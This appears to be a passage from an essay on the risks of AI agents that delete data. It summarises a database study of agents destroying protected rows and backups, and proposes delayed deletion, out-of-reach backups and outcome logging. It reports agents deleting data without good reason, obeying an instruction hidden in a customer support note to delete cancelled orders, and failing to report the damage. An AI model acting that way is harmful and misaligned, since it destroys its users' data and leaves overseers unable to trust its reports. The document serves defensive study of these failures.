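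The main measure was permanent loss, meaning the agent destroyed or altered protected rows without good reason and the engine's own recovery tools could not restore them. With the default account, which usually had full rights, permanent loss ranged from 0 of 432 trials on Cassandra to 15 percent on MySQL and SQLite. Across the four main models, it ranged from 3.0 to 16.8 percent.

The agents were no more careful on Cassandra, where they destroyed protected rows in 62 trials, but Cassandra saves a snapshot before it drops or empties a table, and the snapshots restored everything. On ClickHouse, which by default keeps a dropped table for 480 seconds, recovery reduced the loss from 15.7 to 3.9 percent. The researchers added this recovery test after seeing the first results and ran it seconds after each mistake, whereas a person who noticed a dropped ClickHouse table ten minutes later would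 have been too late to recover it.

### What restricted accounts prevented

The researchers repeated the trials with restricted accounts that followed the vendors' advice where it existed. These accounts generally could not drop tables or empty whole databases, but most could still delete individual rows. The table covers six of the nine engines. It counts losses of original rows separately because in 215 of the 392 trials with permanent loss under the default account, the agent destroyed only a backup copy of the orders.

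| Engine | Any protected rows lost: default account | Restricted account | Original rows lost: default account | Restricted account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 0% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% |
| ClickHouse | 3.9% | 3.7% | 3.9% | 3.5% |
| Kafka | 11.3% | 0% | 3.2% | 0% |
| Valkey | 13.2% | 0.2% | 11.1% | 0% |
| PostgreSQL | 13.7% | 5.1% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| MySQL | 15.3% | 6.9% | 7.2% | 6.7% |

Restricted accounts protected original rows on Valkey and Kafka, where they blocked the commands that had caused nearly all the damage. On PostgreSQL and MySQL, they mainly protected the backup copy. Much of the remaining loss came from an instruction, hidden in a customer support note, for automated assistants to delete every cancelled order. The restricted accounts allowed this because they had permission to delete orders.

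In the full-disk task, after the restricted account blocked agents from dropping or emptying a table, some also deleted rows from the same table, in 6 of 36 trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL. This is again the weakness of a blocklist, since the account blocked some commands but not another that could have the same effect.

Backups did better in the scripted tests. Without one, 68 of 80 combinations of mistake and engine permanently destroyed protected rows, and with the vendor's minimum backup setup, none did. The standard procedures worked, but the tests make recovery look easier than it usually is, because each backup came just before the mistake, with no new data in between. A company that restores last night's backup may lose the orders it has received since.

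The other figures are also rough. Each engine had only 36 versions of the tasks, and repeated runs usually gave the same result, so the 432 trials contain much less information than 432 independent trials would. Allowing for this, the researchers put MySQL's loss rate between 7 and 25 percent. They also cleared a change log on MySQL that might have helped recover some data, and on Valkey they put the live data where an agent's commands went by default, which made some wipes more likely. They added the count of original rows to the analysis later. The largest model had 35 billion parameters, with about 3 billion active at a time, so the loss rates may not apply to leading commercial agents. The researchers also make a database tool, although their own agent was not in the study.

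The broader result is more reliable because it follows from how the database engines work. Whether a mistake became permanent depended heavily on what the database kept, and an operator can change what it keeps without waiting for a better model.

### Rules for a company that uses agents

**Deletion should be delayed.** The agent should move data into a holding area, and separate software should erase it only after a waiting period. The hosting provider changed its system to delay deletions this way after the PocketOS incident. The waiting period has to be long enough for somebody to notice a mistake. In the earlier example, deleting a volume brings a benefit of 100 but causes a loss of 100,000 if somebody needs the data, which happens once a year, on a random day. Suppose also that the loss is only 500 if the data is restored in time.

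| Waiting period | Deletion is worthwhile if the probability that somebody needs the data is below |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0010 |
| 30 days | 0.0011 |
| 180 days | 0.0020 |
| 330 days | 0.010 |
| 365 days | 0.20 |

A month's delay barely helps, and most of the benefit comes in the last few weeks of the year. For data used once a year, the company should therefore wait slightly more than a year. The held data still takes up space, so a company with a full disk needs cheaper storage elsewhere.

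**Backups should be out of the agent's reach.** In the database study, agents told to free space often deleted the backup first, which makes sense if it looks like a duplicate. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) recommends putting the recovery path outside the "failure domain", the part of a system that a single failure can damage. In practice, the agent's account should not be able to delete backups, turn them off or shorten how long the company keeps them.

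**An agent should need new permission when the target or purpose changes.** A permission to delete scratch volumes on a test server should record the server, the reason and the expected number of deletions. Before using it on the main server, or deleting ten times as many volumes, the agent should go back to the gate, as a significant new use goes back to the EPA. The company can also avoid the problem in *Inhance* by defining "new" as "not yet reviewed". Then, if it discovers that an agent has been deleting old logs every night for a year, that practice needs review too. Jarmak similarly advises expanding an agent's authority within one class of action at a time, without counting evidence from another class.

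**Logging outcomes.** A novel action becomes a known one only if somebody records how it turned out. The company should compare the system's state before and after the action, then add later failures and complaints to the same record. It can't rely on the agent for this. In the database study, the agent left no usable account of the damage in at least 20 percent of the trials where damage occurred, mostly because it ran out of turns before writing its report. If a deletion later proves harmful, the company should suspend every permission that relied on it as a precedent and check similar deletions before their waiting periods end.

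### What a backup cannot restore

A backup can restore data that a company has lost, but it can't undo a leak. If an agent publishes patients' records, the company still has its own copy and may never find all the others. Backups can't reverse sent messages or payments either. The database study has no results on leaks because the researchers planned to measure them but never built the test. For actions that a backup can't reverse, a company has to rely on checks beforehand and on limits to how much an agent can send, spend or read.

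Many small permitted actions can also add up to a large harm. Suppose an agent takes 5,000 actions a day, each with a one in 100,000 chance of causing an irreparable loss. The chance of at least one such loss is about 5 percent in a day and 95 percent in 60 days. This risk may still be acceptable. If each action brings a benefit of 100 and each loss does 100,000 in harm, the 300,000 actions bring 30 million in benefit and do an average of 300,000 in harm.

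The calculation fails when the harm from one action depends on earlier actions. Suppose a company has five copies of an archive, and an agent deletes one each month to save space. The first four deletions do no immediate harm, but the fifth destroys the archive. If the gate checks each request against an inventory that still lists all five copies, it will approve every deletion.

*What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* gives the example of an automated system that consistently ranks certain job applicants slightly lower. No single decision stands out, and the effect builds up over many decisions, so it is much harder to see than an outright rejection. Restoring last month's rankings would not give those applicants the jobs that went to other people.

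To find such harms, a company has to examine totals as well as individual actions. If it compared the whole system with its state a year earlier, it would notice the missing copies of the archive, but it would see the effect of the rankings only if somebody had also recorded who got the interviews.
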